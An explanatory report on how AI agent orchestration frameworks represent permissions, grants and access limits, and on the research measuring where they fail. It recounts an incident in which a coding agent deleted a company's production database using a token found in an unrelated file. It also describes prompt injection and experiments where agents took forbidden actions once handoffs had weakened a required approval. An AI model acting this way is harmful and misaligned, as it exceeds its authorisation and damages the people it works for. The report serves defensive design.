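# How AI agent workflows encode permissions, authority and access limits

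## Agents, workflows and permissions: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a database or sending an email, and carries them out by calling software tools. Developers often split a task among several agents, so that one gathers material, another writes and another checks. An orchestration system is the software that decides which agent, model call or tool runs next and passes results between them. Widely used examples include LangChain's LangGraph and Microsoft's Agent Framework.

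Access control concerns who may do what to which resource, and computer scientists worked out most of its vocabulary decades before language models existed. A system of agents needs orchestration to set the order of steps and access control to determine whether each step is allowed.

### Orchestration systems, workflow graphs and routers

Orchestration frameworks all build workflows as graphs, whether they take Python code or offer a visual editor, according to Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*. A workflow graph describes a task as steps (nodes) with connections between them (edges). An edge can carry data, hand over control, or bind a tool to the step that calls it. Steps also read and write shared state, which is a set of named data slots. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026) describes LangGraph's state as holding the user's input,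 intermediate documents, routing decisions, retry counts and the final output. A node is a small function that does one thing, such as retrieving documents or requesting a review.

A handoff is what one agent passes to the next, such as a message, a summary or a plan. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses the same word for the moment when a specialist agent takes over the conversation.

A router is a component that chooses the next step or agent during a run. LangChain's documentation describes it as a step, often a single model call or a fixed rule, that classifies an input and sends it to specialised agents. LangChain uses a separate term, supervisor, for an agent that follows the whole conversation and picks helpers turn by turn. The difference matters little for access control, because both choose the next actor, usually based on a model's interpretation of some text.

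How much the developer decides in advance matters more. In Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang distinguish workflows, where models and tools follow code paths a developer has written, from agents, where the model directs its own process and tool use. Workflows are predictable, while agents can handle tasks whose steps nobody can list beforehand. But Chen and colleagues point out that, with this flexibility, an agent organising its work through free-form prompting may loop, skip a required step or act before checking a precondition.

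Many systems combine the two by placing agents inside some nodes of a fixed outer graph. The graph guarantees that "review" comes before "send", but it doesn't determine which tools the agent calls during "review".

*Faramesh* (2026), which proposes a separate control layer for agents' actions, argues that orchestrators are structurally incapable of authorising anything because they plan and sequence work while the agents execute the tool calls. That seems too strong. LangChain's documentation describes a prebuilt LangGraph node that executes tools, and a developer could put a check in front of it. But someone has to add that check, because connecting a "draft" step to a "send" step doesn't create one.

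### Principals, authority, permissions, grants and approvals

Suppose a sales manager wants to send Alice, a contact at a partner company, a report based on a set of approved customer records. Agent A retrieves the records and drafts the report. Agent B reviews the draft, and Agent A sends the reviewed version to Alice. This example closely follows one in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field by Zhou and Zhang (2026).

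A principal is a user, agent or service in whose name an action takes place. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial whose terms are still widely used in the field, calls the principal the unit of accountability, meaning that when something goes wrong, responsibility is traced back to a principal. The manager, agent A, agent B and the mail service are all principals. A and B are separate principals even if the same language model runs both, because their identities and rights can differ.

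Authority is the full range of resources a principal may access and effects it may produce. A permission is one specific operation or access that a policy allows, such as reading a file but not writing to it. The manager may have authority to access every customer record in the company and to email anyone. Agent A should receive only part of that authority, for this task and under stated conditions. This part is called the grant. An approval is an explicit confirmation, by the user or a designated reviewer, that allows a sensitive action or widens the grant.

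Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, write a grant as a list of eight items:

γ = ⟨issuer, subject, task, C, O, X, Δ, version⟩

For the report, the issuer is the manager and the subject is agent A. C is the set of effects that the grant covers, here reading the approved records and disclosing the report to Alice. O lists the obligations that A must meet before release, here a favourable review from B. X lists the sources that may settle open details, so Alice's address may come only from the company directory. Δ sets the limits on the grant's validity, such as one email before Friday. The version number lets a later check establish whether the manager has changed the grant. C contains effects rather than tool names because, as Wei and Xiong point out, permission to use a mail-sending function doesn't specify which mail the agent may send.

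A grant can also outlast an approval. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a trading agent with standing permission to place orders of up to $10,000. The authorisation for a particular order can go stale while the standing permission remains unchanged.

### Why a working tool is not a permission

An orchestration system usually gives each agent a list of tools it can call. Permission to make a particular call, with particular arguments and for a particular user, is a separate matter. A 2026 incident at PocketOS, which sells software to automotive businesses, illustrates the harm that confusing access with permission can cause.

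CX Today's *Claude-Powered Cursor AI Agent Deletes an Entire Company Database in 9 Seconds* relays the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane. A Cursor coding agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the live system. When it hit a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's infrastructure provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file. The token was meant for routine operations on internet domains but carried blanket permissions over Railway's programming interface. The database was gone in nine seconds. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume.

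Every technical check in that chain passed. The token was genuine, and Railway's interface accepted it for the deletion. But nobody at PocketOS had decided that this agent was allowed to delete production data on this job. No attacker was involved, and Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to an over-privileged credential and the lack of a human confirmation step.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

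Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. If the token the agent used at PocketOS had allowed only domain operations, the deletion would have failed regardless of what the agent decided.

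Complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every protected object against the requester's authority. Saltzer and Schroeder applied this rule to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They also wanted designers to be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the requester's authority may have changed since. Agent systems usually apply the rule through a policy check, a test outside the model that allows, refuses or escalates a proposed action before it runs.

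Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, the system denies access unless a rule permits it. They argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice, because an error in a rule that permits access stops someone from working and that person complains, while an error in a rule that forbids access lets unwanted access through, quite possibly without anyone noticing. They offered all their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, which is a sensible way to read them here too.

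In role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to job functions and then assigns people or programs to those functions. If a "report writer" role includes permission to read customer records, agent A gets that permission by holding the role. This scales well and makes it fairly easy to express separation of duty, which requires different principals for certain steps. Wei and Xiong see a weakness when the role is held by an agent, because the model assumes that code running under a role will behave as the role's designer expected.

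Attribute-based access control decides each request by testing a rule against attributes of the requester, the resource, the operation and sometimes the surroundings, such as the time of day. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), published by the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a rule that lets all nurse practitioners in a cardiology department view the records of heart patients. A new nurse with the right attributes gets access without a new rule. For the sales report, a rule could let any agent acting for a manager access records from that manager's region, provided the records have the status "approved".

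### Four permission boundaries in one task

Even small jobs involve several permission systems. In an example from *Overlaying Governance* (2026), an agent that writes tests for a new software feature needs access to documents under one system and to a code repository under another. Zhou and Zhang identify four boundaries in the report task where someone has to make a new permission decision, because a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next.

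**Reading the records.** The database has to check that the request comes from agent A, on the manager's behalf, and that the records belong to the approved set. This check doesn't control what happens to the records after they are read. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of a client who releases income information to a tax adviser. The adviser may read it, but constraints should stop the adviser from passing it to a firm that prepares mailing lists. They called this putting strings on information, and found that few computer systems attempted it and that the mechanisms were incomplete. The current equivalent is a label that travels with data and records who may read it.

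**Delegating the review.** When A hands the draft to B, a separate principal, B receives any customer information it contains. A therefore needs authority to share that information, which its permission to read the records did not include. How much access B should get depends on the purpose of the review. B needs only the draft to check the prose, but also needs some of the records to check the figures. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) sets the rule that a delegating agent passes on access only to the strict subset of resources that the sub-task requires.

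**Passing text to a hosted model service.** Agent A can summarise the records on the company's own machines or send them to a model that another organisation runs. Both options may look the same on a workflow graph, as a node marked "summarise" with one arrow in and one arrow out, but the hosted version discloses the records to an outside service. This is probably the easiest boundary to overlook, because people rarely think of a processing step as sending customer data to a third party.

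**Sending the result outside.** The grant allows only the reviewed version to be sent, only to Alice, and only after B's approval. Zhou and Zhang show how a system can lose these conditions even when every component works correctly. The manager's policy correctly records that the summary may go to Alice, but the system then issues agent A a credential that gives general permission to send mail and leaves out the recipient restriction. If A addresses the report to Bob, the mail service validates the genuine credential and delivers the report. To prevent this, either the mail service must receive the restriction and check it, or another component must check it before the request arrives.

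### Why agents are harder to authorise than fixed software

Wei and Xiong argue that access control has always relied on the assumption that trusted code fixes the set of requests, whereas an agent writes its own requests as it goes. This slightly overstates the contrast, because people also make up requests as they go, and access control has long worked for them. But an agent that reads a customer's letter may start following instructions in it, which an employee would not normally do. Zhou and Zhang explain the difficulty more precisely.

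It begins with the plan, which is often incomplete when the user hands over authority. Agent A may find out which records matter, or which tool suits them, only after looking at intermediate results. A tight grant can block useful work, and a loose one covers a good deal that A will turn out not to need. The choice of plan also changes what least privilege demands. Suppose one plan processes the approved records locally and another sends a broader dataset to a hosted analysis service, and both would produce a good enough report. A tool that trims permissions to fit the hosted plan can do its job perfectly and still permit a disclosure that the local plan avoids. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the comparison to come earlier. Write Π for the plans that reach the required quality, R(π) for the permissions that a plan π requires, and G for the permissions available under the current grant. The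 planner should look for

π ∈ Π such that R(π) ⊆ G,

that is, an adequate plan whose needs already fit inside the grant. If it finds none, the system can ask the user for a specific extension, propose a reduced result or seek clarification. Comparing plans is not always clean, as they admit. One may need sensitive local access and another an outside disclosure, and neither is better under every policy.

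Information can properly influence a decision without carrying any authority to make it. A should use Alice's address from the company directory, but it should not act on the sentence "also copy Bob" in a retrieved customer document, although both reach the model as text in the same context. Text that poses as an instruction in this way is called prompt injection. Wei and Xiong sort what an agent reads into three roles. Data may inform the content of the report, evidence may settle a choice that the grant left open, and only authority may change the grant. An item's role depends on where it came from, and its wording cannot change that role. Restricting the form of an answer is no substitute for assigning roles by source. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks some source whether a draft is ready for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no", and even this one-word answer can send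 confidential data out of the company.

An agent's actions can take effect after the permission or task behind them has ended. Alice may change jobs, or the manager may withdraw approval, after Agent A queues the email but before it is sent. Agent B may continue reviewing a draft that A has abandoned. A may still have a stored copy of the records after losing the right to read them. Saltzer and Schroeder described a version of this problem in which an owner revokes access to a file while someone is using it. Letting the user finish may expose sensitive data, but cutting the user off may ruin the work. With agents, the effect of revocation depends on how far the action has progressed. Revocation can block the next read, but it does not by itself cancel a request that a service has already accepted, and it cannot recall a report that Alice has opened.

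Conventional distributed systems partly address duplicate actions by giving each operation a fixed identifier, so that a service can recognise a retry and ignore it. But an agent may change the operation when it tries again. If the email to Alice times out, agent A may reword the message, split it in two or switch to a different tool. The new attempt then lacks the original identifier, so the service can't recognise it as a duplicate.

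## What a workflow graph records and what it leaves out

The manager's permission for the sales report limits it to approved records and one recipient, and requires a review. LangGraph can run the job from fewer than twenty lines of Python, but only the review condition appears in that code.

### The sales report as a graph

The code below follows the pattern in LangChain's *Build checklist for the Graph API*.

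```python
class State(TypedDict):
    records: list[str]
    report: str
    verdict: str
    recipient: str

g = StateGraph(State)
g.add_node("retrieve", fetch_records)
g.add_node("draft", write_report)
g.add_node("review", review_report)
g.add_node("send", send_report)

g.add_edge(START, "retrieve")
g.add_edge("retrieve", "draft")
g.add_edge("draft", "review")
g.add_conditional_edges("review", next_step,
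                        {"approve": "send", "revise": "draft"})
g.add_edge("send", END)
graph = g.compile()
```

The four nodes are ordinary Python functions. The line that adds `write_report` would look the same whether the function made a single model call or ran a whole agent with its own tools. `State` lists the slots of shared data, which LangGraph calls channels. Each channel has a reducer, a rule for combining a node's update with the existing value. By default the new value replaces the old one, according to LangChain's *Graph API*, but a developer can choose another rule, such as adding to a list.

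A plain edge always leads from one node to the next. After the review, the function `next_step` reads the current state and returns "approve" or "revise", which the dictionary maps to the name of a node. The graph is the same whether `next_step` looks for a fixed word in the verdict or has a model choose the branch based on agent B's comments. LangGraph runs in rounds, and by default it stops a run only after 10,007 of them. A redraft and a review take one round each, so B could send the report back about 5,000 times before LangGraph stopped the run.

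A developer can also add a pause point by calling `interrupt()` inside a node. LangGraph then saves the state and waits indefinitely for someone to resume the run with a value such as "true" or "false". When the run resumes, the node starts again from its first line, as LangChain explains. If `send_report` emails Alice and only then pauses for approval, she gets the report before anyone approves it, and gets it again when the run resumes.

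Chen and colleagues translate graphs from different frameworks into one formal structure, so that a single program can analyse them all:

W = (V, E, Σ, κ, λ)

| Part | What it holds | In the sales report |
|---|---|---|
| V | Steps, with their inputs and outputs | start, retrieve, draft, review, route, send, mail, end |
| E | Edges of six kinds: data, control, conditional, tool, handoff, subflow | control from draft to review; conditional from route to send or draft; tool from send to mail |
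| Σ | Channels of shared state, each with a reducer | records, report, verdict, recipient |
| κ | The kind of each step: agent, tool, router, loop, human, subflow, start or end | draft is an agent, route is a router |
| λ | Labels on steps and edges that describe behaviour, such as mandatory inputs, routing targets and roles | review has the role "reviewer" |

In this notation, the conditional edge after the review becomes a separate step, "route", and the mail tool also counts as a step. A subflow is a workflow inside another workflow. κ assigns each step exactly one kind, and λ attaches zero or more labels to each step or edge. Each workflow also has an execution model, which describes how its framework schedules steps and merges their results.

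### Three questions about the sales report

The graph doesn't show which records the drafting step may read. It shows that "draft" runs after "retrieve" and that a channel called `records` exists. A database query inside `fetch_records` determines what that channel contains, so the graph would be the same if the query returned every customer in the company instead of the approved set.

Separating the order of steps from the movement of data helps to establish whether a model may pass records on. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) describes a workflow through four design choices. The control graph lists the permitted delegations and handoffs, and the message graph specifies who receives each output. The routing rule selects the next action based on the run so far and the remaining budget. The state contract sets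 out who can modify a piece of shared work, how updates merge and where a run can resume.

In the sales report workflow, the control graph and the message graph differ. Control passes from one step to the next, but every LangGraph node receives the full state by default. The raw customer records therefore reach `send`, which needs only the finished report and an address. A reader could work out these flows from the code, but not whether the manager had agreed to them. The flows also cover only data passed between nodes, so they leave out any hosted model that `write_report` calls.

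The graph shows which sequences are forbidden. No edge runs from "draft" to "send", so a run that follows the edges cannot email an unreviewed draft.

However, a LangGraph node can also choose its successor directly by returning a `Command`. If `write_report` returned a `Command` naming "send", the draft would skip the review. A developer can declare where a node may go, but LangChain's *add_node* says that this list affects only the drawing of the graph, not its execution. A `Command` also doesn't cancel a node's fixed edges. Suppose a developer draws a fixed edge from "review" to "send" and has the review node return a `Command` to "draft" whenever B finds a mistake. When B finds one, both paths run, and Alice receives the faulty report while agent A is correcting it. LangChain advises developers not to combine fixed edges and `Command` routing on one node.

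A graph also sets the order of steps but not of the tool calls within them. A rule such as "no outside email after reading a restricted record" depends on what the agent has already read during the run.

### How far a graph can carry permissions

Graphs do carry some permissions. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) argues that orchestration affects safety directly, because the controller determines which actions are possible, when an agent can loop and where verification happens. If only the "send" step has the mail tool, the drafting agent cannot use that tool, whatever it reads in a customer's letter. Assigning a tool to a step is therefore a form of permission, though a coarse one. A missing edge between two steps also prohibits moving from one to the other, as long as no node can jump there without an edge.

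Developers can also add a guard step between "review" and "send" that compares the address with the company directory and ends the run if they differ. This check is useful if `send_report` is fixed code that takes the address from the `recipient` channel. If `send_report` is an agent that fills in the address itself, it may ignore the address that the guard checked. Even with fixed code, a step running at the same time could replace Alice's address after the guard has approved it, because any LangGraph node can write to any channel.

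The largest gap in a workflow graph is probably what agents do inside its nodes. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Hu Wei, 2026) surveyed 70 open-source agent projects and found that 42 use a plain loop, in which one model reads an ever-longer context and chooses the next action. If an agent has to edit code and then test it, that order is recorded only as text that the model has to take into account, even when the loop runs inside a node.

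A workflow graph also leaves out credentials. LangChain's server can give an agent credentials for acting on behalf of the logged-in user, if the developer sets this up. According to LangChain, the platform puts the user's details in a configuration object and passes it to the graph and all its nodes. So a drafting step can receive the same user credentials as a sending step, even though it has no reason to send anything.

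Shared state is easier to restrict. A developer can give "send" its own input schema that omits the raw records, or create a private channel that only "retrieve" and "draft" share. These features help keep data from steps that don't need it, but they are weaker as a confidentiality control because LangChain does not, by default, hide such channels from streaming, the live feed of a run's progress. A program reading the feed could still receive the customer records.

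If the router, `next_step`, uses a model to decide whether B's comments amount to approval, the graph guarantees only that the decision leads to "send" or "draft". A sentence in a customer's letter could end up in the draft, then in B's comments, and sway the model towards "approve". Anyone assessing the graph should therefore assume that the router may take any available branch. Chen and colleagues make the same assumption when they analyse workflows automatically.

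### Step-level controls in current frameworks

LangGraph's `add_node` function has options for retries, timeouts, caching, error handling, tracing, delayed execution and the input schema. It has no options for specifying which principal a step acts for, which credential the step uses, what data it may read or who may receive its output.

The closest a workflow graph comes to recording access limits is a free-form metadata field, which other software can read and enforce. For example, the *LangGraph integration* for Temporal, a system for running long-lived programs reliably, requires every node's metadata to specify one of two ways of running the node, and raises an error if the entry is missing. A developer could put "approved records only" in the same field, but would have to write the code that enforces it.

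LangChain has an access control system, but it applies to the server's resources rather than to the steps of a graph. As LangChain describes it, a developer writes handlers that allow, refuse or filter requests for threads (saved conversations), assistants, scheduled jobs and stored data. Such a handler could prevent one sales manager from opening another's thread. Self-hosted servers have no authentication by default. When several handlers match a request, only the most specific one runs, so a general handler that refuses everything gives no protection if a more specific one is too lenient.

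Microsoft's Agent Framework connects steps, which it calls executors, in much the same way. Microsoft's *Workflow Builder & Execution* shows a builder that joins a processor, a validator and a formatter with two `AddEdge` calls. Developers set approval on individual tools. In Microsoft's tutorial, a developer marks a function as "always_require", and the agent's caller must then get a person's approval before the function runs. AG2, an open-source framework descended from Microsoft's AutoGen, has a similar wrapper that asks the user to allow or deny each call to a tool. AG2's *Approval Required* recommends the wrapper for sending emails, making payments and deleting resources. LangGraph developers can get the same effect by putting `interrupt()` inside a tool.

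Attaching the control to the tool makes sense because the check then applies in every step that uses the tool. But the check is also the same in each of those steps. If "draft" and "send" share one mail tool, both get the same approval prompt, even though the drafting step should never send email. To set different limits for the two steps, the developer has to give them different tools.

### Control flow, data flow and authorization

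Researchers who study business processes met this problem long before anyone built workflows from language models. *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (dos Santos and Ranise, 2017) covers twenty years of work on workflows whose tasks only certain people may perform. It describes a workflow from at least three perspectives: control flow (the order of tasks), data flow (the data that tasks consume and produce), and authorization (who may carry out each task).

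In one example, someone requests a bank loan, the bank obtains an external and an internal credit rating in either order, and someone approves the loan. The data affects which steps run, since the bank skips the external rating for loans below €10,000. Authorization rules out some runs that the order of steps would allow. Different people must handle the two ratings, and whoever handles the internal rating may not approve the loan.

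Dos Santos and Ranise draw this process in BPMN (Business Process Model and Notation), a widely used standard for such diagrams. The diagram shows the tasks and their order. A separate table beside it lists who may perform each task, and dashed lines marked "≠" connect tasks that different people must perform. BPMN can group tasks into lanes by role or department, which covers simple assignments, but it has no standard symbol for requiring different people, so rules like this are left to annotations and separate policies.

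The sales report needs the same kind of rule, because B's review is of little use if A can perform it. In the survey's notation, the constraint is ({draft}, {review}, ≠), and an assignment satisfies it only if different principals perform the two steps. The LangGraph code has no place to state this constraint, so the graph would look the same even if a developer ran both nodes under one identity.

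Even a complete description from all three perspectives would leave out part of the manager's grant. Authorization in this research mainly covers who performs a task, and data flow covers which data the task uses. Neither directly covers which data a task is *allowed* to use or who may see the result. Dos Santos and Ranise also note that few of the studies they surveyed consider data flow. This gap matters more for agents, because a model makes some of the decisions that a process designer would normally make in advance. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the name of the next step during a run, which may not match any existing step.

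### Finding faults in the wiring

Chen and colleagues have done the most detailed study so far of failures in these graphs. They collected 861 issue reports from the public trackers of 13 open-source frameworks and excluded problems with configuration, the software environment or model quality. This left 783 bugs caused by the workflow's own logic.

They sorted these into six categories, based on a close reading of 31 widely discussed reports. In the first five, a workflow stalls or never stops, passes on data in the wrong form, routes work to the wrong place, lets steps overwrite each other's results, or leaves an embedded workflow without an input it needs. The sixth, role and interrupt violations, is the closest to access control.

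About a quarter of the bugs, such as a route to a node that doesn't exist, are visible in the shape of the graph. The rest depend on how the steps and channels behave. For example, two workers that write to the same channel at the same time look harmless in a diagram, but one result may disappear if the channel has no suitable reducer.

To find such bugs before a workflow runs, Chen and colleagues built an analyser called APSIS. It translates the workflow into the formal structure described above and searches it for twelve patterns. Two of them concern roles and interrupts. One detects a coordinator that has tools of its own, and its main case amounts to the following rule:

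fire(v) ⇐ role(v, manager), attr(v, declaresTools)

APSIS reports any step that has the manager role and also declares tools. The rule comes from an AutoGen case in which a developer gave tools to a group-chat manager that was only supposed to coordinate turns. The other pattern detects misplaced pauses, such as two human approvals in a row with no branch between them, or a pause before any agent has produced something to approve.

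Chen and colleagues tested APSIS on 135 reproducible bugs from six frameworks, each paired with its corrected version. APSIS found 84% of the bugs, and 91% of its warnings were correct. For role and interrupt violations, both figures were 89%. The frameworks' own checks found none of the 135 bugs. LangChain says compilation checks for orphaned nodes, for example, but Chen and colleagues show a LangGraph workflow with an unconnected node that compiles without an error or warning. They also tested three language models as judges, which found 77% to 88% of the bugs but wrongly flagged 49% to 67% of the corrected workflows.

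The labels for behaviour made a large difference. APSIS found half of the bugs in the test with only its structural patterns, and the behavioural patterns added another 46. Half is more than the "one quarter visible" figure would suggest, so that figure is better read as a rough description of the collected reports than as a limit on what structural checks can find.

When run on more than 40 active open-source projects, APSIS found 36 previously unknown bugs. Maintainers have fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. This is stronger evidence than the benchmark, because the benchmark comes from the same reports as the categories. Several of the new bugs affected access. In one project, a final revision reached the user without passing the reviewer. In another, separate customers shared a memory store. A third bug allowed an approval to resume the wrong run. None of these three bugs required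 a malicious user or a stolen credential.

APSIS detects wiring faults without checking them against an organisation's access policy. The benchmark includes only bugs that leave a trace in the graph, so the 84% figure doesn't cover harmful behaviour that leaves no trace there. A sales workflow could retrieve every customer's records, send them to an outside model and email the result to Bob without matching any of the twelve patterns. Similarly, the coordinator rule flags a manager agent with tools even if the company has authorised them, but doesn't flag a drafting agent with a mail tool that the company has forbidden.

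Developers can add patterns of their own, and the notation has room for new labels. A company could label the steps that may send email and write this rule:

fire(v) ⇐ edge(v, mail, tool), ¬role(v, sender)

A check of the workflow graph would catch a developer who had connected the mail tool to "draft" by mistake, but not a sending agent that addresses the report to Bob, because the agent chooses the address only when the workflow runs.

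## Writing permissions as instructions to the model

Developers usually deal with choices that an agent makes during a run, such as which address to put on an email, by writing a rule in plain language and giving it to the model. For the sales report, agent A's instructions might read:

> Use only the approved customer records. Do not send the report until agent B has approved it. Send it only to Alice, at her address in the company directory.

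These three sentences cover more of the manager's grant than the whole LangGraph program did, but nothing outside the model enforces them.

### How a written rule reaches the model

A developer can put a rule in the system prompt, the standing text a model receives before the user's messages. In a team of agents, each agent's system prompt usually contains a role description, such as "you review reports and do not send them". A rule can also arrive in a handoff, when one agent tells the next what it may do. Some frameworks separate the written role from the technical limits. In magelab, the framework released with *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a role is a system prompt that sets out an agent's responsibilities, and the developer sets the agent's tools and its links to other agents separately.

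At each step, the orchestration system sends the model the rule, the task, the tool descriptions and whatever the agent has read so far. The model responds with text, which may include a tool call such as "send this report to Bob". The orchestration system then runs the call, and nothing checks it against the rule unless a developer has added a policy check.

The rule therefore works only by making some responses more likely than others. If everything else the model reads stays the same, adding a good rule makes a forbidden call much less likely, but it doesn't reduce the probability to zero, as taking away the mail tool would.

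### Why a written rule cannot guarantee compliance

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, argue that a model samples its decisions about what to do next from a probability distribution, just as it samples the words of a summary. Telling the model to run a check before writing a file makes it more likely to do so, but only ordinary code can ensure that the check runs. In their example, the task is to fetch and summarise eight web pages. A loop in a program fetches all eight, while a model controlling the loop may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early.

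Even a very low failure rate matters when a workflow runs often. Suppose agent A obeys "do not send before review" in 999 runs out of 1,000, and the company produces 1,000 reports a year. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one report goes out without a review is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Real failures are probably not independent, because the same confusing letter or tight deadline can recur. An attacker can also keep rewording a malicious instruction until one version works. A better model would improve on 0.999, perhaps by a lot, but the company would still depend on how often the model follows its instructions.

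Adding rules to the prompt has diminishing returns. Qi and colleagues describe a set of instructions with more than twenty rules on matters such as file names and the order of writes. Citing earlier studies, they report that models follow some of these rules but stop following others within a few steps, and that beyond some point each new rule competes with the rest for the model's attention. This is a problem for access control because the easiest response to any incident is to add another rule to the prompt.

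The word "sampled" slightly overstates the role of randomness. Developers can often remove most of the randomness by setting a model to pick the most probable next word every time. The system would then be more repeatable, but nobody could list all the letters, drafts and review comments that would lead agent A to send too early.

Qi and colleagues propose that a program control the order of steps and call the model only for work that needs judgement. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, their agent completed 86.8% of tasks in at most 15 steps using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The benchmark's leaderboard lists the same model at 72.1% with up to 100 steps. This is good evidence that code-controlled agents complete more tasks, but it doesn't measure whether they respect permissions. Their design also relies on the model to judge whether a check has passed, so it has the same weakness as a router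 that uses a model to interpret B's comments.

### How a requirement turns into a remark

A rule in an agent's system prompt keeps the same wording throughout the run, but agents may reword a rule passed through handoffs each time they summarise the work for the next agent. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested how well handoffs preserve such rules.

They studied blockers, which are unmet requirements that forbid an action until someone resolves them. They describe a blocker with four fields:

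z = (s, q, o, f)

Here s is the stop status, q is the unresolved prerequisite, o is the authority responsible for resolving it, and f is a safe fallback. For the sales report, s is "do not send", q is a favourable review, o is agent B, and f is holding the report and asking B for the review.

In each test case, a reviewer model with access to the full policy first identified the blocker. Another model call then produced a handoff containing text, a recommended action and some status fields. Finally, an executor model without access to the full policy read the handoff and chose from a fixed list of actions. The tasks included requests to export customer data, share documents outside the company and change audit logs.

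Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 of these episodes on six model configurations. The reviewer identified the blocker correctly in every episode, and the underlying permissions stayed fixed, so a forbidden action couldn't have come from a reviewer's mistake or a policy change.

In one example, the reviewer notes that a vendor summary lacks the security approval it needs before anyone shares it. The model writing the handoff mentions the approval but describes it as "a formality" that should not hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

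The same thing could happen to the sales report. B tells A, "Do not send the report before I have approved it." When A summarises its progress for the sending step, this becomes "Review is still outstanding." The summary would pass a check for factual errors, but it no longer forbids sending the report before B approves it. An agent with a Friday deadline could send the report and leave the review for later.

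Sun and colleagues call a blocker deactivated when the handoff has lost or weakened its force as a condition on acting. They compared direct transmission of the blocker with several ways of rewriting it:

| What happened in the handoff | Blocker deactivated | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Direct transmission of the full blocker | 0% | 0% |
| Ownership deferral: a later agent inherits the unresolved approval | 76.7% | 60.8% |
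| Repeated assurances that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Multihop compression: summaries over several stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Plan assimilation: the plan or deadline comes before the blocker | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Precedent substitution: a similar past case stands in for approval | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Compression that preserves the structured fields | 27.8% | 0% |

Multihop compression damaged the most handoffs, but ownership deferral led to almost twice as many forbidden actions. The outcome therefore also depends on how the executor responds to the handoff. Deferral may be worse because it leaves the executor to decide for itself whether it has permission. In one example, a stored note looks like authorisation, and the handoff makes the executor responsible for checking it but doesn't name anyone who could grant approval.

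Fairly ordinary summarising can deactivate blockers and lead to forbidden actions. In a separate comparison with 48 episodes per procedure, a light summary deactivated 25% of blockers and led to no forbidden actions. A normal handoff, which simulated two rounds of summarising, deactivated all of them and led to forbidden actions in 54.2% of episodes. The two procedures also differed in framing and format, so the extra round may not account for the whole difference.

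Workflow frameworks did not prevent this. Sun and colleagues rebuilt the three stages in AutoGen and LangGraph and ran eight episodes for each combination of framework and handoff type. With ownership deferral, the executor chose a forbidden action in six of eight episodes in AutoGen and five of eight in LangGraph. These samples are small, but the result is unsurprising, since a workflow graph can guarantee that a handoff follows the review without controlling how the model words it.

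The rate of forbidden actions varied widely between models. Across all types of handoff, including the undamaged ones, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while DS-V4-Pro in its thinking mode chose one in 58.3% of episodes. More reasoning didn't always help. In a smaller test of 68 episodes per configuration, GPT-5.4 chose forbidden actions in 17.6% of episodes with extended thinking and in none without it. A company that relies on written rules may therefore change its effective permissions when it switches models, even if nobody edits a prompt.

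These percentages don't estimate how often deployed agents break rules. The tasks were synthetic, and the executors picked abstract action labels rather than sending real emails. The permissions never changed, and in the multi-stage conditions a single model call simulated the whole chain of handoffs. Sun and colleagues designed the rewrites to put pressure on the blocker, and they instructed the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and caveats as non-blocking. Once a requirement had become a caveat, an executor that went ahead was arguably following its instructions. The experiment does show that a correct finding can lose its binding force as it passes between agents, even when every relevant fact remains visible.

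### Repairing the handoff or reminding the agent

Sun and colleagues then tried two kinds of remedy on 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged. They ran each handoff through two executor set-ups, giving 128 executions per test. With no remedy, the executors chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of executions.

The first remedy was to put the blocker back into the handoff. Restoring all four fields cut forbidden actions to 0% and raised the share of executions in which the model recognised the blocker from 6.2% to 99.2%.

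The stop status seems to account for most of the effect. In a related test with freshly generated handoffs, adding only the stop status cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to 0%, while adding only the prerequisite cut them to 73.4%. For the sales report, this suggests that "B has not approved the report" has little effect on its own and that the agents need to keep passing on "do not send". A developer could store that status in a separate channel of shared state instead of relying on each agent to repeat it. The other fields are still useful because the stop status alone doesn't specify what would allow an agent to continue.

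The second remedy changed what the executor saw when it chose an action, but not the handoffs. A mild prompt to check for visible authorisation reduced forbidden actions to 1.6% (2 of 128 executions). A stricter prompt, an instruction to request human approval, and the result of a simulated permission lookup each reduced them to 0%. But 95.3% of the handoffs were still deactivated. If agent A saved its note about the outstanding review and another agent later used that note without the same reminder, the original problem could return.

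This is also the study's best evidence for written rules, since three of these four remedies were only instructions. A clear rule at the moment of action can apparently make up for a badly worded handoff. Some of the improvement may come from the layout, because these tests also displayed the proposed action next to the safe fallbacks.

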